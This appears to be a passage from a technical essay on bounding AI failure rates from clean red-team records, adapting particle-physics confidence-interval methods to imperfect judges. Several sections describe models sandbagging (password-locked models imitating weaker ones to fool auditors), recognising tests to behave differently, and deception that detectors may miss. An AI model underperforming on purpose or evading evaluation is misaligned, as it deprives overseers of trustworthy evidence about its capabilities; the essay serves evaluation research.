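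| Rate being bounded | Sensitivity known to be 0.9 | 5% chance of a blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | 3.1×10⁻⁴ |
| Unseen failures | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.6×10⁻⁵ |

The limit on total failures rises, as it should, but the limit on unseen failures drops by 36%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.947 misses about half as many failures as one with a sensitivity of 0.9. The same unseen rate therefore implies about twice as many hits, which makes a clean record stronger evidence against that rate. A blind judge always produces a clean record, but this possibility adds only 5 percentage points to the average, which is below the 10% cut-off. At 95% confidence the cut-off is 5%, and the same calculation gives no upper limit. Evaluators should therefore not use this average to bound unseen failures if there is any real chance that the judge is blind.

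### Conditions for a material fall

For the total failure rate, the Feldman–Cousins limit falls by more than a per cent or two only when four conditions hold together. The evaluator has to subtract a substantial number of expected false alarms, count fewer flags than that number, average over the sensitivity in both halves of the likelihood ratio, and treat the false-alarm rate as much better known than the sensitivity. When the count equals the expected number of false alarms, the published falls are under 1%. A low count is not unusual. With six expected false alarms and no real failures, she would see four or fewer flags in 29% of tests. The other three conditions are choices that she can avoid.

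Published AI studies that correct for a judge's errors have mostly dealt with common events, where the count is far above the expected false alarms. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, a classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. In validation, it detected 52 of 63 vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. At those rates, the corrected share is 26.5%. False alarms account for only about 4 of the 26 percentage points flagged, so the falling limit does not arise.

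The table lists the main combinations of data and method. Its entries for the averaged limits on confirmed hits and raw flags apply when the mean sensitivity stays fixed as σ grows.

| Data | Method | Effect of a less certain sensitivity | Suitable for a safety bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed hits | Averaged one-sided limit | Rises | Yes |
| Clean record, no false alarms | Feldman–Cousins, averaged | Rises overall, with dips of up to 2% | Yes |
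| Clean record, no false alarms | Ranking by sensitivity reading | Falls by 27% at a σ of 30% | No |
| Fewer raw flags than expected | Feldman–Cousins, both halves averaged | Falls by 7% in the example | No |
| Fewer raw flags than expected | Hill's ordering | Rises slightly | No, because the low limit depends on luck |
| Fewer raw flags than expected | CLs | Rises | Yes, if the false-alarm rate is well measured |
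| Raw flags, all treated as real | Averaged one-sided limit | Rises | Yes, but loose |
| Unseen failures, clean record | Averaged one-sided limit | Can fall by a third or more if the judge may be blind | No |
| Unseen failures, clean record | Split-error bound | Rises with fewer controls at the same detected share | Yes |

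## When the test may be nearly blind to the failure

Every bound so far assumes that the test detects real failures about as well as it detects controls. That assumption can be badly wrong. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, the test may never create the situation in which the failure occurs, or the system may recognise the test and underperform. In each case, the evaluator could observe no failures at almost any true failure rate.

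No treatment of σ covers these possibilities, because σ describes how precisely she knows her test's sensitivity to the controls. Running ten thousand controls would bring σ close to zero but wouldn't show that real failures resemble the controls. From here on, r is the failure rate in real use, so ε includes the chance that the test triggers the failure.

### A chance that the sensitivity is zero

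Let w be the probability that the test is blind, meaning that ε is zero for real failures. Otherwise ε has its nominal value, and s is the number of true hits the evaluator should then expect. Averaging over the two cases gives the chance of no hits as

w + (1 − w)·exp(−s).

More trials raise s, which shrinks only the second term, so the average never falls below w. A 90% limit needs the average to reach 0.10, and a 95% limit needs it to reach 0.05. There is therefore no finite 90% limit once w reaches 0.10, and no finite 95% limit once w reaches 0.05, however many trials she runs. For smaller w, the limit is

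s = ln[(1 − w)/(α − w)],

where α is 0.10 or 0.05. At 95% confidence, a w of 0.02 gives ln(0.98/0.03) = 3.49, and a w of 0.04 gives ln(0.96/0.01) = 4.56. The last column applies the 95% limit to 10,000 clean trials with a nominal sensitivity of 0.8.

| w | 90% limit on s | 95% limit on s | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.7×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.02 | 2.51 | 3.49 | 4.4×10⁻⁴ |
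| 0.04 | 2.77 | 4.56 | 5.7×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | none | none |
| 0.08 | 3.83 | none | none |
| 0.10 | none | none | none |

The 95% limit for a w of 0.04 is less reassuring than it looks, because four of the five percentage points of error it allows are taken up by the possibility that the test is blind. In that case the failure rate could be anything.

The standard deviation of the sensitivity does not show whether the test could be blind to the failure. A 5% chance of blindness corresponds to a σ of 23%. A gamma distribution with the same mean and σ gives a 95% limit of 3.24, only 8% above the limit for a known sensitivity, while the mixture that includes blindness gives no limit. The log-normal and certain gamma distributions that *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) recommends to physicists avoid infinite integrals because they give almost no weight to a detector that sees nothing.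 That is reasonable for a detector that has already recorded particles of the same kind, but an AI evaluator often has no record of the test detecting similar failures.

A confirmed hit would help her, since it proves that the test is not blind to that kind of failure. If she can then set w to zero, her 95% limit for one hit is 4.74. A clean record gives a higher limit than that when w is above about 0.042.

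### Why profiling gives no limit either

Suppose the judge detected 18 of 20 controls, but the evaluator doesn't know whether real failures are equally easy to detect. Her model then needs separate sensitivities for controls and real failures, and the control results provide information only about the first. For any candidate failure rate, profiling can set the sensitivity to real failures to zero, which makes a clean record certain. The profile likelihood ratio is therefore 1 at every rate, so no threshold excludes any rate. The same happens with a single sensitivity if the judge detected none of the controls.

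A cleverer method would not help, because the failure rate is the rate of detected failures divided by the sensitivity, and the sensitivity may be zero. *Ratios* (2007) describes Gleser and Hwang's theorem that a method that always returns a bounded interval for a ratio may miss its stated confidence level by any amount, unless the true denominator is bounded away from zero. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), Dufour showed in 1997 that a valid 95% confidence set for a parameter with no upper bound must be unbounded at least 95% of the time near the point where the data no longer determine the parameter.

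A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the equivalent of an unbounded interval runs from 0 to 1. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that when language models are used as judges and their reports may be unrelated to the truth, a valid 95% interval must cover this whole range at least 90% of the time.

If the test is blind and the system fails in every run, the evaluator still gets a clean record, with no hits. A valid 95% upper limit must reach the true failure rate of 100% in at least 95% of such tests. Every such test produces the same clean record, so the limit after a clean record must be 100%.

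Adding judges or rewording the prompts doesn't change this, because ten judges that all pass a transcript may all have missed the same failure. Chen and colleagues allow the judges' errors to depend on each other in any way, since language models share training data and training methods.

### Controls that are easier than real failures

Complete blindness is the extreme case. If real failures are half as detectable as the controls, the correct limit is twice the one the evaluator reports, and a small σ does not rule this out.

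*AuditBench*, which tests models with planted behaviours, shows how much the choice of control can matter. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Averaged over the investigator's tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the models whose planting method made the behaviour easiest to find, and in 22.2% on those whose method made it hardest. If the chance of bringing out a failure varied in the same way, an evaluator who used the easy models as controls for a system like the hard ones would report a limit too low by a factor of 2.3. The researchers warn that benchmarks built on a single way of planting behaviours can create false confidence.

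For deliberate deception, it is unclear what a good control would be. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to create a false belief. The available substitutes are ambiguous. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex, and a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Even if a detector catches every one of these controls, they alone cannot show whether it would catch all strategic deception or none of it.

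### How well testers find hidden capabilities

A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities in an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts can detect this. A red team prepared five language models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the input contained a kind of password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on computer-security challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not underperform on purpose, but Baobab and Maple had harmless quirks meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

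In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. Its members read transcripts, tried prompts that might improve performance, and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
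|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

Under the rules, a classification was correct if the blue team gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a harmless model at most 50%. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably exaggerated some of its probabilities to meet the thresholds, but it would have cleared the wrong model anyway.

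Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. Prompting improved some harmless models more than it improved Cedar. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, and the blue team didn't trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its literature review that such probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

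Training worked much better. A single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, although the researchers confirmed this for Oak only after the game because the blue team had run out of time. Training also improved some harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for bounding a dangerous capability, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training for this purpose. Training is less useful for bounding a tendency, such as deleting files without permission, because there is no hidden skill to restore.

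These results do not give a value for w. In each phase the blue team missed one of two sandbagging models, which is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. The researchers say that one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, cannot support a quantitative detection rate. The planted cases may also be harder to catch than real ones, because the red team built underperformance directly into its models, so they had no need to reason about it where a monitor could read the reasoning. But a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist the training that worked on Cedar and Oak, which would make real cases harder to catch. Still, the study makes it hard to assume a w of only a few per cent for a model that has the ability and a reason to underperform.

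### What a clean record is worth as evidence

Kaur reaches the same problem by asking how far a clean record should change someone's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a hit if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After n independent trials without a hit, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The strength of the evidence from a failed red-team campaign depends on how much more often the campaign succeeds against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed campaign is no evidence at all.

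An evaluator therefore has to measure q₁ on a positive control (a model known to have the dangerous capability) and needs at least an upper bound on q₀. Without a positive control, she cannot tell a safe system from a test that never works. Kaur adds that if the tested system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a q₁ measured on the control will be too high and the clean record will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

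To multiply the odds by τ or less, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)].

Suppose an unsafe system produces hits in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%. It then takes 458 trials with no hits to cut the odds that the system is unsafe to a tenth of their starting value (τ = 0.1). If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 4,602.

The formula assumes independent trials. If trials are clustered, it understates the number needed by a factor that the evaluator can estimate. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the number needed rises from 458 to about 1,560. A chance that the test is blind is a much bigger problem, because blindness affects every trial at once. The next table uses the same hit rates and adds a 4% chance that the test is blind, whether or not the system is safe.

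| Clean trials | Odds cut by, if the test certainly works | Odds cut by, with a 4% chance of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 357 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 458 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 915 | 100 | 1.2 |

Beyond about 360 trials, each further clean trial makes the record weaker evidence of safety. After 915 clean trials, a blind test is the more likely explanation, because a working test would find nothing only 1% of the time, even in an acceptable system. A blind test finds nothing in either an acceptable or an unacceptable system, so its results can't distinguish them. If an acceptable system never fails, more clean trials don't weaken the evidence, but they can never reduce the odds that the system is unacceptable by more than a factor of 1/w, which is 25 here.

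Kaur warns in general terms that if a model infers it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation, that strategy caps the total information from all the trials.

The same reversal occurs in software testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study safety-critical software that passes every test, and calculate the least confidence an assessor can justify. If she gives any weight to the possibility that test results are positively correlated, a long enough run of successes eventually lowers her confidence that the software meets its target, because the tests may have been too easy or the checking procedure may have missed failures. The exception is software that may have no faults. If she is initially 70% confident of that, her confidence levels off instead of falling, but it can reach 95% only if the probability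 she initially gave to correlation is below about 3.7%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that a conservative calculation that allows for doubt about independence can closely approximate the confidence an assessor would get by assuming independence. An evaluator with little doubt therefore loses little by including it, but the table shows that an evaluator with a 4% doubt about blindness loses a great deal.

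### Choosing w

The averaged chance of no hits is linear in w, so an evaluator who is unsure of w needs only its mean. The evaluator can estimate this mean by planting many kinds of failure and counting the kinds that the test misses entirely. If it misses none of K kinds, a uniform prior gives a mean of 1/(K + 2). Detecting all 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* would give 6.3%, which is too high for any 95% limit. With no kinds missed, the evaluator would need at least 19 kinds to get a 95% limit, and 48 to bring the mean down to 2%. This estimate also treats the planted kinds as a random sample of the real ones, and nobody can check that assumption for failures that haven't been seen.

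General rates of human error suggest a minimum for w. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a very small calculated risk is often smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. It cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do, and treats this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. If ordinary mistakes put w at 1%, the 95% limit on s rises only from 3.00 to 3.21. The estimate does not cover a system that hides its behaviour.

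Their reasoning also shows why w can matter even when a limit exists. The overall risk is the risk if an argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case. Suppose w is 0.04 and the evaluator would expect a failure rate of 1% if her test were blind. That possibility alone adds 4×10⁻⁴ to the expected failure rate, more than the 95% limit of 3.7×10⁻⁴ for a test that certainly works.

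A second, independent test is the best way to reduce w. Suppose two tests each have a 20% chance of being blind, so neither can give a 95% limit alone. If their blindness is independent, the chance that both are blind is only 4%. The averaged chance that both find nothing is (0.2 + 0.8·exp(−s))² when each has the same s, and it falls to 5% at s = 3.52. With 10,000 clean trials in each test and a nominal sensitivity of 0.8, the limit is 4.4×10⁻⁴. But two tests that the same model can recognise are not independent, and if the chance that both are blind reaches 5%, there is again no 95% limit.

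### Bounds that depend on a stated sensitivity

An evaluator could object that w is mostly guesswork and that a bound should not vanish because someone raised a guess from 4% to 5%. She could instead state a minimum sensitivity and report the bound it implies. Chen and colleagues show that if the sensitivity is at least a, the failure rate is at most the flagged share divided by a, and that no tighter bound is possible without further information. For 10,000 clean trials, the 95% limit is 0.037% if the sensitivity is at least 0.8, 0.3% if it is at least 0.1, and 3% if it is at least 0.01.

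This reply is partly right. The conditional bound does not require a value of w, and readers who disagree about the sensitivity can substitute their own figure. It is also the right bound for failures that the system has no reason or ability to hide, such as careless mistakes in routine tasks, where controls can be realistic.

Even with this condition, someone deciding whether to release a system still has to judge how likely it is that the sensitivity is below a. Ord and colleagues point out that risk reports in general give the probability of a disaster given that their argument is sound, but readers need the overall probability. If the chance that the sensitivity is below a is 5% or more, and the sensitivity could then be zero, the clean record cannot support an unconditional 95% bound of any size, and the case for release has to rest on other evidence.

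## Checking coverage and reporting the bound

A limit can rise with σ, as expected, and still be below the true rate too often. The profile limit with the large-sample threshold of 2.71 never falls as the sensitivity becomes less certain, yet its coverage can drop to 69%. Conversely, the construction that breaks ties between clean records by their sensitivity readings covers the true rate at least 90% of the time, but its limit falls as σ grows.

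Exact coverage alone doesn't show that a method is useful. An evaluator could ignore her data and randomly report a limit of 100% with probability 0.9 and a limit of zero otherwise. This procedure has exactly 90% coverage for any failure rate above zero. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also want a limit to tighten as the uncertainty shrinks and to approach the limit for a known sensitivity. An evaluator needs to check both properties.

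### What changes between repetitions

Coverage refers to repeated tests, so the evaluator has to decide what a repetition is. Physicists have simulated three versions.

| Redrawn each time | Held fixed | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | True sensitivity and its estimate | Conrad and colleagues, first test |
| Hits and true sensitivity | Estimate of the sensitivity | Conrad and colleagues, second test; *Multiplicative scale uncertainties in the unified approach for constructing confidence intervals* |
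| Hits and estimate of the sensitivity | True sensitivity | Tegenfeldt and Conrad; Rolke and colleagues; Heinrich and colleagues |

Coverage can depend considerably on whether each repetition draws a new judge or keeps the same one. For the judge that is equally likely to catch all unauthorised deletions or 60% of them, the Cousins–Highland 90% limit after 10,000 clean trials is 3.11×10⁻⁴. If the true failure rate is just above that, the limit is too low whenever a test has no hits. This happens in 4.5% of tests if the judge catches everything and in 15.5% if it catches 60%. If each repetition draws a new judge at random, the limit is too low in 10% of tests, which matches its stated 90% coverage. If the judge stays the same, coverage is either 95.5% or 84.5%, depending on a sensitivity the evaluator doesn't know.

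Her claim concerns one system and one judge. If she ran the test again, the judge's sensitivity would be the same, but the control results would differ because she would sample new controls. The third version therefore matches her claim, and *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* describes it as the typical case in particle physics too. Redrawing the true sensitivity makes sense for someone who relies on bounds from many judges, such as a regulator, and only if π(ε) describes how sensitivity actually varies among those judges.

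### Coverage studies of averaging and profiling

Conrad and colleagues tested Feldman–Cousins intervals averaged over the efficiency, with 12 expected background events and six signal sizes between 12 and 42. When they held the true efficiency fixed at its estimated value, coverage was too high, and the excess grew with σ. This is expected because the interval allows for an error in the efficiency that never occurs in these simulations. When they redrew the true efficiency each time, coverage hardly changed with σ.

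The second result is weak evidence of good coverage for a single judge. The simulation draws efficiencies from the same distribution that the method averages over, which almost guarantees good coverage. The same limitation applies to *Multiplicative scale uncertainties in the unified approach for constructing confidence intervals*, which studies large counts with values of σ up to 30%. Over a million simulated experiments per setting, coverage was within one percentage point of 90% for signals between 0.5 and 10 standard deviations. The upper limits rose roughly with the square of σ, as they do for small counts.

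Tegenfeldt and Conrad ran the more relevant test, with a fixed true efficiency and a new estimate in each experiment. Coverage was two to four points too high for σ up to 40%. For signals above six events, mean coverage rose from 92% with a known efficiency to 94% at a σ of 40%. *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* reports the same rise in an earlier, smaller test with signals of three and six events and no background, which is closer to a red-team count.

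These results are reassuring about averaging, but they were obtained for efficiency estimates with Gaussian or log-normal errors, not for estimates based on a handful of controls. Tegenfeldt and Conrad also suggest that experimenters could adjust the confidence level to remove the excess coverage. Basing that adjustment on mean coverage would be risky for a safety bound, because coverage can average 94% and still be much lower at some failure rates.

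Heinrich and colleagues simulated the fully Bayesian limit with three expected background events. With a flat prior on the rate, coverage stayed above 90% over the range they plotted, for σ of both 10% and 20%. A prior proportional to 1/√s gives tighter upper limits, but its coverage fell to about 87% in places.

Rolke and colleagues tested profiling with a binomial efficiency measurement, which is the kind that controls provide. They set the true efficiency to 0.85, simulated 100 controls, and ran 10,000 experiments at each of 600 combinations of signal and background. With their adjustments for low counts, coverage of the nominal 90% intervals was good, with only very small shortfalls.

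The coverage calculations left out runs in which the method returned no limit, because no wrong interval would be published in those cases. This matters when the efficiency is poorly measured. With a Gaussian model and a true efficiency only twice its error, 35% of runs gave no limit, and coverage among the rest was 96%. An evaluator can instead treat such a run as giving a limit of 100%, which is never too low, but she should report how often this happens.

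### Calibrating the threshold by simulation

Profiling fails at low counts mainly because its threshold comes from large-sample theory. A computer can find a better threshold by simulation. Acero, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *The Profiled Feldman–Cousins technique for confidence interval construction*, describe how they do this for NOvA, an experiment that measures how neutrinos change type. Applied to a red-team test, the method has four steps for each candidate failure rate:

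1. Find the sensitivity that best fits the observed hits and controls at that rate.
2. Simulate many tests with that rate and sensitivity, including new controls.
3. Calculate −2 ln λ for each simulated test and find the value below which 90% of the results lie.
4. Keep the candidate rate if −2 ln λ for the real data is no higher than this value.

If the sensitivity is known, this is the ordinary Feldman–Cousins method. For zero hits, it gives an upper limit on s of 2.44, while the large-sample threshold gives 1.35.

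Acero and colleagues checked coverage by simulating 1,000 datasets at each of two points, then another 1,000 for each of those datasets. The large-sample threshold worked well at one point but clearly undercovered at the other. The simulated thresholds came closer to the stated coverage overall. The researchers left NOvA's systematic uncertainties out of this check, and they say that no method can guarantee correct coverage for every value of the nuisance parameters.

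The first step is the weak one, because the best-fitting sensitivity may be far from the true one. If the judge detects all three of three controls and there are no hits in 10,000 trials, profiling sets the sensitivity to 100%, and every simulation uses that value. The upper limit is then 2.44×10⁻⁴, the same as if the judge had detected 20 controls out of 20.

The Berger–Boos method is safer. It computes a p-value for every sensitivity within a confidence range, takes the largest, and adds the chance that the range misses the true sensitivity. Acero and colleagues find this computationally infeasible for confidence intervals in their problem, which has about 50 systematic uncertainties. It is easy when sensitivity is the only nuisance parameter. If the p-value is the chance of n or fewer hits and the range has only a lower limit, the method gives the split-error bound.

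### Why averaging failed for discovery claims

Averaging over an uncertain background can undercover badly when physicists claim a discovery. Cranmer, in *Statistical Challenges for Searches for New Physics at the LHC*, considered a search with 100 expected background events, estimated from a comparison region of the same size. When that region contained 100 events, averaging over a Gaussian required 178 events in the signal region for a five-sigma discovery, while averaging over a gamma distribution or profiling with a Poisson likelihood required 185. The Gaussian rule was actually a test at only 4.2 sigma.

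One reason is that the Gaussian is too narrow when the background estimate is too low. Suppose the comparison region contains only 70 events although 100 were expected. A count that low happens about once in 1,000 repetitions. The physicist uses √70, or 8.4, as the standard deviation, which puts the true background 3.6 standard deviations above her estimate. Under her Gaussian, the probability of a background at least that high is about one in 6,000.

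Such errors matter a great deal for a five-sigma claim, which allows a false discovery only about once in 3.5 million repetitions. An upper limit at 90% or 95% depends on outcomes that occur 10% or 5% of the time, so it is far less sensitive to the tail of the distribution. The dangerous error also differs, since a false discovery comes from underestimating the background and a false assurance of safety comes from overestimating the sensitivity. Cousins and Wasserman likewise distinguish Cranmer's example from the 1992 upper limits.

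An evaluator can still make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 detects at least 19 of 20 controls 6.9% of the time. After 19 detections, the textbook standard error is 4.9 percentage points. A Gaussian with that standard deviation gives sensitivities of 0.8 or less a probability of only 0.1%, compared with 5.8% under the Beta posterior from a uniform prior.

### A coverage check for the evaluator

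The evaluator can check her own method with a short program:

1. Choose a grid of true failure rates and sensitivities that covers every plausible combination.
2. At each grid point, simulate the number of controls detected from a binomial distribution and the number of hits from a Poisson distribution with mean N·r·ε.
3. Compute the upper limit from these two counts, exactly as for the real data.
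4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often the limit is below the true failure rate.

For a 95% limit, the share of misses should not exceed 5%, apart from simulation noise, which is about 0.2 percentage points at that rate with 10,000 repetitions. The evaluator should look at the worst grid point rather than the average because she doesn't know which point describes her system.

One grid point is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose she has 10,000 trials and only three controls, the true sensitivity is 0.5, and the true failure rate is 8×10⁻⁴, so the expected number of hits is four. Her method treats the share of controls detected as the exact sensitivity. The table gives the resulting 95% limits in units of 10⁻⁴, with the probability of each outcome in brackets.

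| Hits | 1 of 3 controls (37.5%) | 2 of 3 controls (37.5%) | 3 of 3 controls (12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1.8%) | 8.99 | 4.49 | 3.00 |
| 1 (7.3%) | 14.2 | 7.12 | 4.74 |
| 2 (14.7%) | 18.9 | 9.44 | 6.30 |
| 3 (19.5%) | 23.3 | 11.6 | 7.75 |
| 4 (19.5%) | 27.5 | 13.7 | 9.15 |

Every limit below 8.00 is a miss. With two controls detected, the limit falls below 8.00 if there are zero or one hits, which adds 0.375 × 9.2% = 3.4% to the miss rate. With three detected, it falls below 8.00 if there are up to three hits, which adds 0.125 × 43.3% = 5.4%. The total miss rate is 8.9%, so coverage at this point is 91% instead of 95%. In 12.5% of tests, the judge detects no controls and there is no limit. If the evaluator left those tests out, as Rolke and colleagues do, the miss rate would be 10.1%.

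At this point, the fully Bayesian limit falls below the true rate only when the judge detects all three controls and there is at most one hit, which happens 1.1% of the time. The split-error bound never falls below the true rate, because its lowest possible value is 12.6×10⁻⁴.

The grid needs closely spaced failure rates. Heinrich and colleagues explain that coverage jumps whenever the true rate passes one of the possible limits, but changes smoothly with the true sensitivity. In this example, the plug-in method misses 8.5% of the time at a rate of 9.4×10⁻⁴ and 11.9% at 9.5×10⁻⁴, because the limit for two hits and two detected controls lies between those two rates. The evaluator should therefore place grid points just above the possible limits. She can also avoid simulation noise by adding up the probabilities of all pairs of counts.

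So far the check assumes that the judge detects real failures as often as it detects controls. The evaluator can drop this assumption by simulating the hits with a lower sensitivity. Suppose the judge detects 90% of controls but only 45% of real failures, and the true failure rate is 2×10⁻³. With 20 controls, the 95% split-error bound falls below the true rate in 23% of tests. The evaluator can't use a coverage check to find out whether such a gap in sensitivity exists, but she can use this one to see how much the gap would reduce coverage.

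### Checking for a falling limit

As a second check, the evaluator recomputes the limit with fewer controls, keeping the number of hits and the share of controls detected the same. The limit should not fall, because knowing the detection sensitivity less precisely should not tighten the bound.

The fully Bayesian limit and the split-error bound both passed the coverage check in the earlier comparison, where the judge detected 90% of controls. Coverage is harder to achieve when the detection rate is low, which can happen if the test rarely triggers the failure, even if the judge catches it when it occurs. The table gives 90% limits for 10,000 clean trials, in units of 10⁻⁴.

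| Controls detected | Observed share taken as exact | Cousins–Highland, uniform prior on ε | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 58.4 |
| 1 of 20 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 181 |

The Cousins–Highland limit falls by 4% when the number of controls drops from 100 to 20. The uniform prior raises the mean sensitivity to 5.9% with 100 controls and to 9.1% with 20, and the larger increase with 20 controls more than cancels the effect of the extra uncertainty. The fully Bayesian limit triples, which is more sensible because the sensitivity estimate with 20 controls rests on a single detection.

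She should repeat the check for several hit counts. If she subtracts expected false alarms, she should include hit counts well below the expected number of false alarms, where averaged Feldman–Cousins limits fall.

### What to report

Readers should be able to recompute the bound and replace any assumption they doubt. The table shows a complete report for an invented test in which the judge flagged two transcripts and people found both flags false.

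| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trials, and what counts as one | 10,000 independent runs |
| Hits before and after review | 2 before, 0 after |
| Controls detected and tried, and their source | 18 of 20, planted deletions |
| False alarms expected after review, with their uncertainty | 0, because people read both flagged transcripts |
| Method and ordering rule | Fully Bayesian, one-sided upper limit |
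| Priors or constraints | Uniform for the failure rate and the sensitivity |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Limit with the sensitivity taken as exactly 0.9 | 3.33×10⁻⁴ |
| Limit including uncertainty about the sensitivity | 3.54×10⁻⁴ |

The last two rows are best reported together because their difference shows how much the uncertain sensitivity adds to the bound, here about 6%. If the full limit is lower than the one that takes the sensitivity as exact, something is wrong. This happens in the earlier 90% example with one control detected out of 20, where the Cousins–Highland limit is 45.4×10⁻⁴ and the limit with exact sensitivity is 46.1×10⁻⁴. A reader who saw both would notice the problem without running any check. For readers who want guaranteed coverage, the evaluator could add the split-error bound, which is 5.4×10⁻⁴ for the table's example.

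Stating an uncertainty's distribution matters as much as stating its σ. *Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches* (2012) found that p-values from 2011 searches for supersymmetry, a proposed family of new particles, differed significantly from those expected if no such particles existed. The paper gives overstated background uncertainties as the most probable cause and recommends that experimenters report the approximate distributions of their uncertainties whenever possible. If evaluators reported the same information for many AI tests, outsiders could check whether the stated uncertainties are realistic.

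The evaluator has to fix the method before she sees the data, because coverage is a property of the whole procedure, including any choice she makes along the way. Aguilar-Saavedra, in *Computation of confidence intervals for Poisson processes*, warns that flip-flopping can lower coverage. Choosing among several valid limits after seeing the data can lower it too.

The same applies to the controls. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 detects 18 or more of 20 controls 21% of the time. If the evaluator tries two sets of 20 and reports only the better one, her chance of a result that good rises to 37%. She should therefore decide the number of trials and controls, the review procedure and the code in advance. Simulated thresholds like NOvA's depend on the observed data, so she cannot compute them beforehand, but she can fix the rule that produces them. If she has to correct a mistake in the method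 afterwards, she should report the limits from both versions.
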